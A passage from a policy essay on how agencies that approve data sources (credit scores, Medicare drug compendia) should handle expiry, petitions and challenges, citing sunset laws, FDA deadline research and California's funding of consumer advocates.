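Expiry dates have had mixed results elsewhere. From 1976 onwards, more than 30 American states passed "sunset" laws under which public agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. The reviews took a lot of work and closed few large agencies, and several states gave them up. Approvals that expire are therefore likely to be renewed automatically unless the source has to requalify. The approver could require a new accuracy test for each renewal, with a short extension if the test is late so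 that lenders aren't left without a source.

### A right to propose or challenge a source

Anyone may ask CMS to add or remove a compendium, and anyone may ask FHFA to open a new round for credit scores. Several of Medicare's compendia were added through such requests. The right to ask helps less when the approver is slow. The 2018 law gives Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac 180 days to decide on a complete application, with up to two 30-day extensions, but under FHFA's rule an application isn't complete until the companies have obtained the data for testing it. The two new scores were approved 32 months after the call for applications.

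Firm deadlines can lead to worse approvals. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding holds, a rushed approver admits worse sources, so an approver who misses a deadline should have to explain the delay in public, and the source shouldn't be approved automatically.

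The right to challenge a listing has to exist before anyone is harmed. The Supreme Court's ruling on the citizenship lists left the states waiting until the federal government injured them, and an injury in an election may last only one day and be impossible to undo. A certified-source statute could let states, consumer groups and people whose records are in a source ask for a review as soon as the approver proposes to list that source.

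Few of those people have the time or money to do so. Since 1988, California has addressed this in car insurance by making insurers pay the costs of consumer advocates who contribute substantially to a rate hearing. Consumer Watchdog, which receives much of this money and so has a stake in the system, says its challenges have saved drivers billions of dollars. Insurers say the hearings delay rate changes they need. Still, suppliers already pay to argue their side. With similar funding, a tenants' group could propose verified rent payments as a source, and the approver would have to test them or explain in writing why she wouldn't.
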